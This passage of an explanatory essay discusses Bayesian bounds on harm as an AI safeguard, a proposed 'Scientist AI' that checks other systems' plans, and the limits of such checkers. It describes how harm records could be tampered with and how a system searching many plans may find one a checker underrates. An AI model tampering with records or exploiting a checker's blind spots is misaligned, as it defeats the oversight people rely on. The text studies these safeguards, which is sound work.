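The records of harm may be unreliable too. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. Both fit the data equally well until some harm goes unrecorded. A cautious enough method is likely to keep both theories until then, so it could block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory. But the contractor's dumped coolant was missing from the operator's records from the start, and each month without a recorded spill counts as evidence against the theory that he is dumping it.

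Bengio and colleagues list several other problems that researchers would have to solve before using the bound as a safeguard. They would have to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something a computer can estimate. Calculating the weights exactly is impractical for realistic sets of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the bound and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing its own goals. This AI could check the plans of other systems.

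Turner's warning about graders applies to such a checker too, because a system that searches millions of plans may find one whose risk the checker underestimates. Limiting the search, as a quantilizer does, would make this less likely but would also exclude some of the best plans that the checker could have correctly approved.
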